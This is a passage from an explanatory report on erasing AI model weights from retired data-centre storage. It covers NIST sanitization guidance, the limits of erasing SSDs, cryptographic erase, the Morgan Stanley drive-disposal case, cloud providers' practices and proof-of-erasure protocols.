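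NIST's announcement of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) defines sanitization as making access to data "infeasible for a given level of effort". Whether a drive is clean therefore depends on who might try to read it. Someone who buys a used drive online will probably try free recovery software, but a drive that held the weights of a frontier model might attract an intelligence agency.

### Clear, purge and destroy

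The guide has three methods, in order of the effort they should withstand. The table applies the July 2025 draft's definitions to an SSD.

| Method | What the operator does | Who should be unable to recover the data | The drive afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwrites every address the user can reach, or resets the drive to its factory state | Someone using the drive's normal connection | Usable |
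| Purge | Uses a dedicated command to erase the flash memory or destroy the drive's encryption key | A laboratory with the best current techniques | Usually usable |
| Destroy | Melts or burns the drive, for example | A laboratory with the best current techniques | Unusable |

In the draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard give a nation state as an example of an attacker with such a laboratory. They also advise against the old practice of overwriting a drive many times, sometimes as many as 39, because the extra passes add very little protection. They recommend purge or destroy instead for an organisation that needs more than clear. Connolly's *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, a summary for the data-erasure company Blancco, reports that the final version recommends purge over clear whenever possible.

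The draft advises against shredding and pulverising, two familiar ways of destroying a drive, for all but the least sensitive data. SNIA, a storage industry association, says that a 2 mm square of a hard disk's platter can hold large amounts of recoverable data. At one terabit per square inch, roughly the density of a modern hard disk, that piece would hold almost 0.8 GB. A thief would need about 2,000 such pieces, in the right order, to assemble Kimi K3's 1.56 TB. Reassembling them would be a huge job, and melting or burning the disk would make it impossible.

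Degaussing, which scrambles a disk with a strong magnetic field, does not work on flash memory because flash stores data as electric charge. The draft described it as a potential way to destroy magnetic drives, but in the final text, as Connolly quotes it, degaussing "does not currently constitute a destroy sanitization technique". *The Storage Security Shake-Up* (Chandramouli, Suhler and Hibbard, 2026), a set of slides from January 2026, lists whether degaussing purges or destroys as an open question.

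### Which method a drive of weights needs

An organisation first rates the harm that disclosure of the data would do as low, moderate or high. It then asks whether it will reuse the drive and whether the drive will leave its control. According to Connolly's description of the final version's flowchart, purge suits any drive that the organisation will reuse internally. It may also suit drives rated low or moderate that leave the organisation, but those rated high should be destroyed.

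NIST does not say what rating a model's weights should have. A developer of a frontier model would presumably choose high, which leads to the following:

| Drive | Likely method |
|---|---|
| Held only a public model, such as Kimi K3 | None needed for the weights |
| Held secret weights and is moving to another of the developer's servers | Purge |
| Held secret weights and is going to a buyer or recycler | Destroy |
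| Held secret weights and no longer responds to commands | Destroy |
| Is part of a cloud company's virtual storage | Cryptographic erase, a form of purge |

The first row follows the draft's example of a mass-produced program on an unopened DVD, which an organisation can throw away without erasing it. The drive may still hold sensitive data, such as users' prompts.

The draft treats a drive as still under the organisation's control during repair if the repair contract protects the data. A drive that goes back to its maker under warranty and won't return is outside that control. To keep control of a failed SSD holding secret weights, a developer would have to forgo the replacement drive or negotiate a warranty that lets it keep the old one.

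In the last row, the customer cannot reach the physical drives, which may also hold other customers' data. The cloud company decides whether to destroy a drive, so Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend in the draft that customers understand their purge options before they store anything sensitive.

The draft also tells organisations to consider how long data will stay sensitive. Model weights lose commercial value as newer models overtake them, but weights that could help someone build a weapon remain dangerous.

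### Where weights and GPU memory fit in

Citing a policy of the US National Security Agency (NSA), the draft exempts unclassified media from sanitization if they have never been in a classified system and contain no personal data or material marked for official use only. Media holding a private company's model weights would usually meet those conditions, so the company could use the passage as an excuse not to sanitize them.

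Other passages make that reading hard to defend. The draft's definition of confidentiality includes protecting proprietary information, and it allows disposal without sanitization only if disclosure would cause no financial loss or other harm. Disclosing a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train would clearly cause such a loss. Still, the list of media that need sanitizing centers on government and personal data, so a developer that wants its staff to wipe weights from drives should name weights in its own policy.

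Chandramouli and Hibbard count RAM, a computer's main memory, as storage media, and the same reasoning should cover a GPU's memory. They advise most organisations to concentrate on media that keep data without power. This advice is sensible for unplugged hardware but less helpful for a server that stays on between customers.

For equipment with many kinds of memory, the draft suggests asking the manufacturer for a Statement of Volatility, which lists the components that keep data. For an eight-GPU server, this would help a technician find drives that are easy to miss, such as a small one used only for starting the operating system, but it wouldn't identify which drives had ever held weights. The draft assumes that the organisation already knows where its sensitive data is, and warns that without this knowledge it will probably lose control of some media. This assumption may well not hold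 for AI developers, whose weights can remain in caches, saved GPU states and forgotten checkpoints.

### A programme in place of a list of techniques

The 2014 revision had appendices with instructions for particular types of device. In Revision 2, NIST dropped them and asks organisations to run a sanitization programme with a written policy, trained staff, approved tools and records. For techniques, NIST refers readers to IEEE 2883, NSA specifications or another standard their organisation has approved. Cryptographic erase is the only technique Revision 2 still covers in detail.

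IEEE 2883 is a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE. A SNIA (2022) presentation describes its scope as every location that holds, has held or could hold user data, including spare areas, blocks the drive has stopped using because of errors, and any information that would help an investigator find old data. According to Chandramouli and colleagues, the specification for NVMe, the interface that fast SSDs use, now refers to IEEE 2883 for purge, and so does an Open Compute Project specification for data-centre SSDs.

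IEEE 2883.1, published in 2025, helps organisations choose a sanitisation method. IEEE is also revising 2883 and writing P3406, on how to carry out purge and destruction, and P2883.2, on cloud and virtual storage. P2883.2 could matter most to developers who rent their servers.

Moving the techniques to a separate standard makes them easier to update as drives change, but it also makes a company's claim to "follow NIST 800-88" less informative. A company could make that claim whether it cleared, purged or burned its drives, and it could have approved its own technical standard. Someone assessing a developer should ask which method and technique it used on the drives that held weights, and which edition of which standard it followed.

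### What overwriting misses

Overwriting worked reasonably well on older hard disks, where writing to an address replaced what was there. *Security of IoT Device* (Ahn and Lee, 2022) explains that a flash chip, by contrast, writes data in small units called pages but erases it only in larger blocks, and generally cannot write over a page already in use. When a user overwrites a file, the drive's controller puts the new data on an empty page and changes its map to point there. The old page keeps its contents until the controller erases the whole block.

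The controller also moves data around on its own. It spreads writes across the chips so that no block wears out early, and it collects pages still in use from several blocks to free those blocks. Both processes leave old copies behind. The TRIM command marks pages that a drive no longer needs to keep, but Ahn and Lee write that manufacturers make the resulting erasures infrequent to save power and reduce wear. Users can't reach the old pages, but someone who takes over the controller can do so without removing the chips.

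Drives have spare capacity, called overprovisioning, to make room for all this. The draft gives the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of flash, of which the user can address 900 GB. If the user overwrites every address once, the drive could still hold

$$1{,}024 - 900 = 124\ \text{GB}$$

of old data. A model with 70 billion weights at one byte each takes up 70 GB, so all of it could fit in the space that overwriting didn't reach. The eight-GPU server in the previous section had 30 TB of flash. If its drives had the same proportion of spare space, they would have about 4 TB in reserve, enough for four copies of its 1 TB model.

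The surviving 124 GB is large enough to hold the 70 GB model but may not contain all of it. If the 900 GB were full before the overwriting and the surviving data were a random selection from it, about 14% of each file would survive, or a little under 10 GB of the model. The amount could be much lower, because the controller might also erase and use some of the spare blocks during the overwriting.

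A fleet of servers makes partial survival more serious, because many drives hold the same files. If each drive kept a different random 14%, the share of the model that a thief could collect from $n$ unencrypted drives would be

$$1 - 0.86^{\,n}$$

which reaches about 99% at 31 drives. The thief would also have to undo the scrambling and error correction that controllers apply, and work out where each piece belonged.

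Wiping a single model from a drive in use is even harder. Dedicated purge commands usually work on a whole drive, so an operator who wants to keep the other files has to overwrite the model's files through the normal connection, which has the problems described above. For this reason, the draft recommends sanitizing the entire device over sanitizing part of it, but it allows partial sanitization when the alternative is none at all, such as when one customer stops using a drive that others still use.

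### Cryptographic erase

Many SSDs encrypt everything they store, using a key that the drive generates. To erase such a drive, the operator tells it to destroy the key. The encrypted data stays in place, including any in the spare area, but nobody can read it. Destroying the key typically takes a fraction of a second, while overwriting 64 TB of fast SSDs would take 18 minutes or more.

A drive often encrypts its main key with a second key, which may in turn depend on the user's password. Destroying the second key is enough if no other copy of the main key exists. In the draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard set several conditions for relying on the technique, and weights can easily fall foul of them:

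- **Encryption must come first.** If a developer copied weights to a drive and switched encryption on later, plaintext pages may remain in the spare area, and destroying the key does nothing to them. The draft says not to purge a drive this way if anyone stored sensitive data on it before encryption, or if nobody knows. Drives that always encrypt avoid the problem.
- **Every copy of the key must go.** Companies often back up keys or leave them with a third party (escrow) so that they don't lose data by accident. If a developer releases keys only to attested machines, the key server's backups count too.
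- **The operator must know where the key is.** Software that encrypts a disk often keeps its keys on the same disk, where the controller may have made extra copies. The draft recommends combining cryptographic erase with another method in this case, unless the organisation is confident that it can destroy all the copies.
- **The encryption must be strong.** Recovering the data is only as hard as breaking the key or the algorithm, whichever is weaker.

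The final version is more cautious about data that will stay sensitive for a long time. According to Connolly, it warns that future advances, including quantum computers, could make cryptographic erase insufficient. Someone could keep an old encrypted drive until such an advance made it readable. This seems a smaller risk for most weights than for medical records, but a developer could avoid it by melting the drives that hold its most dangerous models.

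Erasing a self-encrypting drive may also require destroying more than one key. Most of these drives use an algorithm called XTS-AES. Chandramouli and colleagues explain that older versions of its standard let a drive encrypt practically unlimited data with one key, although the risk grows with the amount of data. The 2025 version recommends at most 1 TiB (about 1.1 TB) per key and sets a mandatory limit of 256 TiB. A drive that followed the recommendation would need two keys for one copy of Kimi K3, and a 30 TB drive would need 28. If one key survived, up to 1.1 TB would remain readable. The draft therefore advises buyers to ask whether a single command changes every key.

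Buyers should also ask what happens when an erase goes wrong. The draft includes a sample of the kind of statement it recommends manufacturers publish. In the sample, a hypothetical drive finds a defect where a key is stored, tries to rewrite that spot, continues, and reports success if everything else worked. A real drive that did this might report a successful erase while a copy of the key remained in the damaged spot.

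### Tests of commercial drives

Purge commands are reliable only if the manufacturer implemented them properly, and two drives can accept the same command but do different things. Chandramouli and Hibbard acknowledge in the draft that users may find it "difficult or impossible" to know how a drive carries out an erase.

Wei, Grupp, Spada and Swanson (2011), in *Reliably Erasing Data from Flash-Based Solid State Drives*, checked by taking drives apart. They wrote data that was easy to recognise, ran an erase command, and then read the flash chips directly so that the controller could not hide anything. Of the 12 drives they tested, eight claimed to support the usual erase command of the time. The results for those eight were:

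| Result | Drives |
|---|---|
| Erased the data reliably | 4 |
| Failed unless someone had recently reset the drive, but reported the failure | 2 |
| Reported success and left all the data intact | 1 |
| Encrypted its data, so the researchers could not tell | 1 |

The drive that falsely reported success is the most worrying, because an operator would have had no reason to suspect it. If it had held a model, the buyer could have copied the files intact. Erasure of the encrypted drive is hard to verify because encrypted data looks random whether or not the key still exists, so reading the chips does not prove that the key is gone.

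The researchers also tested overwriting. Two passes over the whole drive were usually enough, but on one drive about 1% of the data remained after twenty passes. None of the methods they tried for overwriting individual files worked reliably.

In *Self-encrypting deception*, Meijer and van Gastel (2019) studied the firmware of SSDs that three manufacturers made between 2014 and 2018, looking for flaws in the drives' encryption. In several models, the encryption key did not depend on the user's password. The drive only checked the password before using the key, so an attacker who changed the firmware could skip the check and read all the data on the drive.

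They were not testing cryptographic erase, and this flaw would not defeat it, since an attacker gains nothing by skipping the check once the key is gone. But they also found that Samsung's 840 EVO stored key information in an area where the controller moves data around to limit wear. When the owner set a password, the drive wrote a new, protected copy of the key, but the old unprotected copy could remain. If a drive handled cryptographic erase in the same way, the old key could remain on the drive with the data it unlocks.

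These drives are now old, and most were consumer models. A brief search found no later public test that read the chips of current data-centre SSDs after a purge command. Ahn and Lee describe a 2018 proposal to wipe individual flash pages by scrubbing them, that is, by forcing the charge in every cell above a certain level. In 2020, another group showed that some of the scrubbed data could be recovered.

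Ahn and Lee propose that drives check their own deletions by comparing what remains in a block with the original data. Flash drives can correct a limited number of wrong bits, so a partly damaged block may still be readable. In their scheme, a deletion passes only if more bits have changed than error correction could repair. A developer could run such a check because it has the original weights, but an outside inspector would need a copy of them, which the developer would be trying to prevent.

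### Verification and validation

Revision 2 separates two checks that people often confuse. In the draft, *verification* means checking whether the sanitization technique finished successfully, and *validation* means checking whether it got rid of the data. Sanitization would pass verification but should fail validation if a shredder ran perfectly but produced pieces that were 50% too large, or if overwriting finished without an error but left old data in the spare area.

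For most purge commands, the draft lets an operator verify the result by checking the completion status, any errors and the drive's health. Operators need not read back samples of the drive unless their organisation requires it. Validation then means weighing the results against the data's sensitivity, the staff's training and the technique's suitability.

There is a case for not reading a drive back after erasing it. Reading it back takes time and can't reach the spare area, where leftover data is most likely to be. After a cryptographic erase it would show little, as with the encrypted drive that Wei and colleagues tested.

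For drives that held secret weights, skipping the sample reads seems a mistake. The drive itself reports whether the erasure succeeded, and Wei and colleagues found one that wrongly reported success. Reading almost any part of it would have exposed the failure. Samples also catch smaller failures. If 1% of the addressable blocks still held readable data, reading 500 at random would find some of it more than 99% of the time. A developer could read that many blocks in seconds and search them for pieces of its own model files. It would still have to trust the manufacturer that the spare area had been erased.

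### L.O.C.K. and checkable key destruction

The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, is trying to reduce this dependence on manufacturers with a design called L.O.C.K. (Layered Open-source Cryptographic Key management). Slides from the 2024 Future of Memory and Storage conference introduced it as a response to drive encryption that varied in quality, was tedious to audit and was very hard to fix once drives were in use.

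In an ordinary self-encrypting drive, the manufacturer's firmware handles the keys. L.O.C.K. moves this work to a separate block of circuits in the drive's controller chip. The block builds on Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that establishes which firmware is running. According to the CHIPS Alliance, the open-source hardware group that hosts the project, the firmware never has access to the key that encrypts the data, and no decrypted key remains in the drive when the power goes off. A bug like the one in the 840 EVO would then be less likely to expose a key, and outsiders could look for bugs in the published design.

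Chandramouli and colleagues note that the L.O.C.K. specification includes sanitization based on fuses, which are tiny components that a chip can change only once. If the drive needs a secret stored in fuses to unlock its data, altering them should destroy the secret, whereas flash memory might keep old copies. A chip has a limited number of fuses, so a drive could presumably do this only a limited number of times.

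Microsoft developed L.O.C.K. with Google, Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm, and says that L.O.C.K. supports "attested secure erase". The drive would presumably sign a statement that it had destroyed the key. This statement would be better evidence than a completion status, because a checker could also confirm which design and firmware had produced it.

Cloud companies have a financial reason to want this. The CHIPS Alliance specification aims to give them more confidence that the key is gone, so that they no longer need to destroy drives. They could then reuse or sell the drives, which would also reduce electronic waste.

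The L.O.C.K. design was close to completion in late 2025. In a workshop that year, *OCP LOCK Integration* (Halvorsen, Lundin and Andersen, 2025) pointed developers to the second release candidate of version 1.0. On 8 October, a talk at the Open Source Firmware Conference (2025) reported progress towards the final version. Microsoft describes L.O.C.K. as implemented in version 2.1 of Caliptra. A brief search found no announcement of the final 1.0 specification or of a drive on sale that uses it, so developers still have to rely on their drives' manufacturers.

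A related specification from the Trusted Computing Group, another industry body, might be more useful to outsiders. Chandramouli and colleagues describe how it lets a drive depend on keys held elsewhere, for both access and sanitization. If a drive needed one key from the developer and another from a regulator, the regulator could make the drive unreadable by destroying its own key, without having to trust the developer's claims. This would not affect copies on other drives.

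### The certificate and the drives it leaves out

After sanitizing a drive, the operator should fill in a certificate. In the draft, the certificate includes the drive's manufacturer, model and serial number, the sanitization method and technique, the tool and its version, how the operator verified the result, where the drive is going next, and the name and signature of the person responsible. Connolly notes that the final version's certificate also mentions validation. A company with many drives can fill in most of the certificate automatically by scanning bar codes.

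The SP 800-88 certificate does not require a description of what was on the drive, and its entry for the data's confidentiality is optional. An inspector could learn from the certificates that a developer had purged 500 SSDs, but not whether any had ever held the weights in question. To find out, the inspector would need the serial numbers of the drives in each server and records of where the model had run. The operator also writes the certificate, so its accuracy depends on the operator's honesty and on the drive's own report of the erasure.

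Serial numbers do let a developer check whether any drives are missing. Suppose a developer bought 2,000 drives of 3.84 TB each for a cluster. If 1,900 are still in the servers and there are certificates for 97 others, three are missing. Each could hold two complete copies of Kimi K3. Even if the 97 certificates are accurate, they don't cover the missing three, which may be in a technician's drawer or on sale online.

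Chandramouli and Hibbard recognise this limit in the draft and recommend recording each drive when it arrives, when it leaves the site where it was last used and when it reaches the site where it will be sanitized. If tracking fails before that last stage, as it did when the US bank Morgan Stanley retired data-centre hardware, the records can show that the organisation sanitized particular drives but not that it sanitized all of them.

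## Morgan Stanley's lost drives and the retirement of data-centre hardware

In 2016, the US bank Morgan Stanley closed two data centres and paid a removal company to dispose of the equipment. Some of the hard drives later turned up on an online auction site with customer records still on them. According to the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Security Lapses Affected Personal Information Belonging to More than 755,000 NJ Residents* (2023), the exposed records included names, account numbers, Social Security numbers and details of customers' investments. The case did not involve model weights, but an AI developer that retires servers has to get the same disposal steps right, and regulators published how they went wrong here.

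### A removal company and two subcontractors

The most detailed account is *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2022), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers and investment advisers, including Morgan Stanley's wealth management business. Morgan Stanley settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC does not name the contractors and calls two of them IT Corp A and IT Corp B.

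The removal company had no experience in destroying data. Morgan Stanley knew this, since its own 2013 assessment listed the company's services as including "local trucking, storage and long distance moving". Under a contract signed in 2014, IT Corp A, an electronic waste company, would wipe and resell the devices. Morgan Stanley would receive 60% to 70% of the proceeds, along with inventories of the devices and certificates for those the contractors destroyed.

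For a short time the plan worked. IT Corp A recorded each device in a database, wiped the ones it sold and issued certificates for the ones it destroyed. Morgan Stanley could have tracked this work in the database, but nobody there checked it.

Early in the project, the removal company stopped using IT Corp A and began selling the devices to IT Corp B without telling the bank. IT Corp B could wipe drives, but nobody asked it to, and it resold the devices thinking they had already been wiped. It issued "certificates of indemnification", which stated only that it had taken possession of the devices and the risk of losing them. The removal company emailed these to Morgan Stanley as certificates of destruction, and Morgan Stanley did not read them. The bank kept paying for wiping that nobody did. It also seems never to have asked for its share of the resale money, though asking might have exposed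 the change of contractor.

The removal company handled about 4,900 devices. Many stored no data, but 53 were disk arrays, which held about 1,000 hard drives in total. The company also took away 8,000 backup tapes. The only evidence that anyone destroyed the tapes is an email IT Corp B sent 18 months later. In it, IT Corp B said that the tapes had gone to an incinerator, but that it had not used the lot number in question.

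### An email from Oklahoma

On 25 October 2017, nearly a year after the project ended, an IT consultant in Oklahoma wrote to tell Morgan Stanley that he could read the bank's data on hard drives he had bought at an online auction. He suggested that the bank get "some kind of verification of data destruction" from companies it sold equipment to. Morgan Stanley bought the drives back from him.

In June 2021, Morgan Stanley obtained 14 more drives from another buyer, 13 of which together contained at least 140,000 pieces of personal information. The SEC said in its announcement, *Morgan Stanley Smith Barney to Pay $35 Million for Extensive Failures* (2022), that the firm had still not recovered the vast majority of the devices, which probably means hundreds of hard drives.

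The encryption that Morgan Stanley failed to use was on separate devices in its branches. These stored fragments of recently opened documents so that staff didn't have to fetch them from a data centre each time. The bank did not switch the encryption on until 2018, and even then a flaw in the manufacturer's software meant that only new or overwritten data was encrypted. Morgan Stanley retired 500 of the devices in 2019 and noticed in February 2020 that four were missing. A wider inventory in 2021, which included devices retired earlier, found another 38 missing.

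These devices stored copies only for speed, much as an inference server keeps a model in its cache folder. Someone planning what to erase could easily overlook them because the main copies were in the data centre.

### Where each control failed

| Control | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Choosing a contractor | The bank hired a removal company that could not erase data |
| Approving subcontractors | The bank vetted neither IT Corp A nor IT Corp B |
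| Reviewing the contractor | The bank lowered the removal company's risk rating to "low" in May 2017, two months after learning of problems with its records |
| Tracking devices | Nobody at the bank read IT Corp A's database or noticed when the entries stopped |
| Checking certificates | Nobody read the documents, which carried IT Corp B's letterhead and did not mention wiping |
| Separating the drives in an array | The contractors moved and sold the arrays with their drives still in place |
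| Encrypting branch devices | The bank switched encryption on late, and older data stayed readable |
| Counting what was left | The bank discovered the missing branch devices only after retiring them |

The controls on certificates seem to have been the easiest to fix, since one person reading one document would have seen an unfamiliar company's name. A deeper problem was that the bank had not kept an appropriate inventory of the customer data on the devices, according to the *Consent Order* (2020) issued by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks. An AI developer would need an equivalent record of which drives had ever held weights.

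The arrays matter for AI servers too. An array's controller splits data across several drives (striping), and the SEC explained that reading the data requires most of the drives, in the right order. In its rules, Morgan Stanley therefore advised staff to use secure transport or to avoid moving several drives from one array together. The contractors sold complete arrays, so each buyer got all the drives in their correct positions.

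Even a careful check of serial numbers can go wrong. In 2017, the removal company sent Morgan Stanley a certificate for 61 other servers, but it did not list their 244 drives. The bank asked for a new certificate, and the serial numbers on that one did not match its records. Each drive had more than one serial number, and the two companies had recorded different ones. The drives no longer existed, so the bank had to use information from the manufacturers to resolve the mismatch. Before an inspector counts a developer's drives, the two should agree on which serial number to record.

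The case cost Morgan Stanley at least $161.5 million:

- The OCC (2020) announced a $60 million penalty on 8 October 2020.
- The SEC imposed $35 million on 20 September 2022.
- Six states agreed a $6.5 million settlement in November 2023.
- Customers who sued received a $60 million settlement, according to Dissent (2023), in *States settle with Morgan Stanley for $6.5 million over data security incidents*.

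All these payments concerned customers' personal information, so they are a poor guide to what losing model weights would cost. The security measures in the states' settlement are more useful. According to the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General, the settlement requires Morgan Stanley to take regular inventories of hardware that contains personal information, get documents showing how contractors disposed of that hardware, and make contractors pass the same security rules to their subcontractors.

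### How Google, Amazon and Microsoft retire drives

Morgan Stanley let its drives leave before anyone had wiped them, whereas the three largest cloud companies say they sanitize or destroy media first. According to AWS's *Data Layer*, an undated page from Amazon's cloud business, media that stored customer data stay under AWS's control until it has securely decommissioned them. Microsoft says in undated documentation that it clears, purges or destroys media before disposal, and that it uses locks, tamper-proof seals and inventory checks when moving equipment. On Microsoft's support forum, a reply to *How does Azure delete the data* (Puli, 2021) described Microsoft's own staff sanitizing failed and retired devices on site.

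Google is changing how it erases retired drives. Google Cloud (2024) described tracking all storage equipment by barcode and asset tag from purchase to destruction. Staff overwrote each retired hard drive with zeros and checked in several steps that it was empty. If they could not erase a drive, they stored it securely until they could crush or shred it. Pescitelli (2025) announced in *The future of media sanitization at Google* that the company would start moving to cryptographic erase in November 2025. He wrote that overwriting was no longer sustainable because modern drives are so large and complex.

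The change should help with SSDs, where overwriting can miss old data, but the result is harder to check than a drive full of zeros. Pescitelli says Google uses independent mechanisms to verify that the keys are gone, so an auditor would have to examine those mechanisms as well as the drives.

Weights that a developer deletes from a rented server can remain on the cloud company's drives for months. Google Cloud commits to deleting customer data within about 180 days, which gives its backups time to expire on schedule. If a cloud company retires a drive in the meantime, the drive could still contain the weights, and only the company's sanitization would remove them.

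These procedures, if followed, would have prevented the main failure at Morgan Stanley. But Morgan Stanley also had strict rules for backup tapes, including destruction within 24 hours and random sampling of the results, and the SEC found that they weren't followed for any of the 40,000 tapes the removal company handled. A company's description of its procedures is therefore weak evidence of what its staff do until someone checks.

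AWS says that external auditors test it against more than 2,600 requirements and may interview employees about how they handle and dispose of media. That is better evidence, but AWS states in its *System and Organization Controls 3 (SOC 3) Report* (2024), a public report tied to an outside audit, that the controls described do not cover the AI models offered through Bedrock, its service for using other companies' models. The drives that hold those models may well go through the same disposal process as any others, but a developer could not rely on this report to show it. AWS has since issued reports for the year to September 2025, and a developer would need to check whether the exclusion still applies.

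The promises about "customer data" have a similar gap. Weights that a developer stores on a rented server would normally count as customer data, but Google's weights for its own models would not, so its promises to customers are little evidence of how it treats its own weights.

The companies also have an incentive to keep drives in use. Amazon (2024) reported that it had recycled or sold 23.5 million components since 2023. It also combines working hard drives from older equipment, which had saved it from buying 295,000 new ones. *Amazon's AWS hardware reuse is measured* (Daoud, 2026) reports that this number had passed one million by July 2026. Amazon says it removes all customer data when it decommissions a server rack. Reuse is good for the environment, but each move is another chance to lose track of a drive, and a buyer can read anything the erasure missed.

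### Which parts of a GPU server can store a model

NVIDIA's DGX H100, a server with eight GPUs, has eight 3.84 TB data drives and two 1.92 TB boot drives for the operating system. It also has many smaller storage components that keep their contents without power, including some in the management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators control the server remotely. The table compares typical capacities with the size of Kimi K3 (1.56 TB), the large open model used as an example earlier. The figures for the smaller components are approximate and vary between products.

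| Part | Typical capacity | How much of Kimi K3 would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Eight data drives | 30.7 TB in total | 19 complete copies |
| One boot drive | 1.92 TB | One copy, if the operating system leaves room |
| Network card with its own processor | Tens of GB, sometimes over 100 GB | Less than a tenth |
| Management controller | Tens of MB to several GB | Less than 1% |
| One firmware chip, on the motherboard, a GPU or an ordinary network card | Tens of MB or less | Less than 0.01% |

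The drives are therefore the main concern for a large model. Serving software has no ordinary reason to write weights to the other parts, although an insider could hide a small model on a network card that runs its own operating system. The small parts may also store passwords or certificates, which is a good reason to reset them before a sale.

A GPU sold without its server is a much smaller risk. Its main memory should lose its contents soon after the power goes off, and its firmware chip is far too small to hold a useful part of a large model. A developer could therefore sell its used GPUs while destroying every drive.

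NVIDIA's usual set-up for the DGX H100 stripes files across the eight data drives. If the server had held one copy of Kimi K3, each drive would contain about 195 GB of it in scattered pieces. A buyer of the whole server would get the complete model, as with Morgan Stanley's arrays. Selling the drives separately would make recovery harder, but still possible if other servers had run the same model.

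The data drives can encrypt themselves, but until the owner sets a key to lock them, they decrypt their contents for anyone who plugs them in. An owner who never set one would have made much the same mistake as Morgan Stanley with its branch devices, but could correct it more easily, by using cryptographic erase before the drives left the data centre.

Newer systems have more drives to count. NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks contain 18 computing trays, each with its own drives, so a technician retiring one rack may have to account for dozens of drives.

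### Resale, leases and warranty returns

Amazon's figures show that a large company resells data-centre parts in bulk, but they do not separate AI servers from the rest, so they do not show how often AI servers are resold with their drives. It is still possible to work out who would have the drives in each situation.

| Event | Who has the drives afterwards | When someone has to act |
|---|---|---|
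| A developer stops renting a server | The cloud company, which had them all along | Before the cloud company reuses or sells them |
| An owner sells a server | The buyer or a broker, unless the owner removes the drives | Before collection |
| A lease ends | The leasing company, unless the lease lets the customer keep the drives | Before collection |
| A drive fails under warranty | The manufacturer, unless the contract lets the owner keep it | Before the drive is posted |
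| A borrower defaults on a loan secured on servers | The lender or its agent | Before the default, by encrypting the drives |

A failed drive may not accept an erase command, which complicates warranty returns. Microsoft says it securely erases or destroys a failed drive before returning it to the manufacturer, and that it completely overwrites the data. A drive that no longer responds can't be overwritten, so destruction would be the only safe choice. Server makers such as Dell and HPE sell service plans that let customers keep failed drives, at an extra cost that is trivial for a developer of a secret model.

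Lenders could also end up with unwiped drives. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, has borrowed billions of dollars against its equipment. If such a company collapsed, its staff might leave before anyone wiped the servers, and a lender that took them would have little reason to know which drives held a customer's model. A developer renting those servers could protect itself by encrypting its files with a key kept elsewhere.

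### What buyers have found on used drives

Researchers have repeatedly bought used drives to see what was on them. In *Remembrance of Data Passed* (2003), Garfinkel and Shelat obtained 158 drives, of which 129 worked. Previous owners had properly erased only 12 of those, or 9%. For *Privacy for Sale*, Blancco and the data recovery company Ontrack bought 159 drives on eBay in 2019 and found sensitive data on 42% of them, although the sellers had said the drives were clean. Blancco sells erasure software, so it benefits from alarming results.

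The two studies counted different things, so the lower figure in 2019 does not show that sellers had become more careful. Neither study looked for model weights, and eBay sellers may be less careful than a large cloud company. The 14 drives that Morgan Stanley recovered in 2021 did come from a data centre, and 13 of them held personal information, but all 14 came from a disposal that had already failed.

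There is no well-known public case of someone recovering a secret model's weights from retired hardware, but this is only weak evidence that it has never happened. Morgan Stanley learned of its loss because a buyer chose to write to it, and it never recovered most of the drives. Someone who found a valuable model might prefer to use it without telling anyone. The developer might not know about the loss, and if it did, it would have no customers to notify unless the drives also held their data.

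Amazon said in 2024 that it expected its servers to last six years on average, but in 2025 it shortened its estimate for some of them to five, citing the pace of AI development. NVIDIA began shipping the H100 in volume around the start of 2023. On either schedule, most servers of that generation would still be in use in late 2026, and retirements would peak in 2028 or 2029.

Researchers could get better evidence by repeating the second-hand studies with drives from used GPU servers. Model files are fairly easy to recognise from their headers. If a random sample of 100 drives contained no weights, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of such drives contain any. They would need a larger sample to rule out a rate of 1%, which would still be serious for a developer retiring thousands of drives.

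## Protocols that make a device prove it has erased its memory

A proof of erasure relies on the size of a device's memory. An outsider fills the memory with new data, then asks for an answer that the device can work out only if it has kept all of that data. A correct answer shows that no older data remains, because the new data takes up all the space. Certificates and inventories, by contrast, depend on the operator's honesty, and an attestation report does not list what is in the memory.

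*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) introduced proofs of erasure for small wireless sensors that might contain malware. An infected sensor could lie about its state, but the malware can't survive once random numbers supplied by someone else fill the sensor's whole memory. Filling a device's whole memory this way would also erase a model's weights.

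### The 2010 protocol

In the simplest version, a trusted computer (the verifier) sends the device as many random bits as it can store, and the device sends them all back. Every bit has to cross the link twice, which is slow. Perito and Tsudik therefore shortened the reply to a message authentication code (MAC), a short value computed from some data and a key:

1. The verifier sends enough random data to fill all the device's writable memory.
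2. The last part of that data, at least 128 bits, serves as the key.
3. The device uses the key to compute a MAC of everything that came before it, and returns the result.
4. The verifier computes the same MAC from its own copy and compares the two.

The key has to arrive after the random data, because the device cannot start the calculation without it and so has to keep all the data until then. If the device only had to return an ordinary hash, it could process each piece of data on arrival and discard it, leaving the old contents of its memory in place.

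Suppose the device tries to keep some old data anyway. It is then short of exactly that much space for the random data. It can't make room by compressing the random data, which has no patterns to exploit, and it can't start the MAC early. The argument holds however fast the device is, but it depends on several assumptions:

- The verifier knows how much memory the device has, and nobody has altered the hardware. Perito and Tsudik note that no software test can rule out hidden data if someone has.
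- Nobody helps the device during the test. A second computer could otherwise store the random data and compute the answer. For wireless sensors, Perito and Tsudik suggest jamming the radio.
- The test program sits in a small read-only memory that malware cannot change.

On a MicaZ sensor with 644 KB of memory, the protocol took about 59 seconds to send the random data and another 28 to 95 seconds to compute the MAC, depending on the method.

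The device can save time by computing the MAC over a random selection of blocks, which the verifier reveals only after filling the memory. If a fraction $f$ of the blocks is missing, checking $t$ of them exposes the device with probability

$$1 - (1 - f)^t$$

With 1% of the blocks missing and 512 checked, this gives about 99.4%. (Perito and Tsudik print 99.94%, which does not match their formula.)

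The data sent to fill the device's memory can also be useful. Encrypted data looks random to anyone without the key, so the verifier can send the device's next program in encrypted form and release the key once the device has passed the test. On a GPU server, the verifier could send the next model's files this way.

### Variants that send less data

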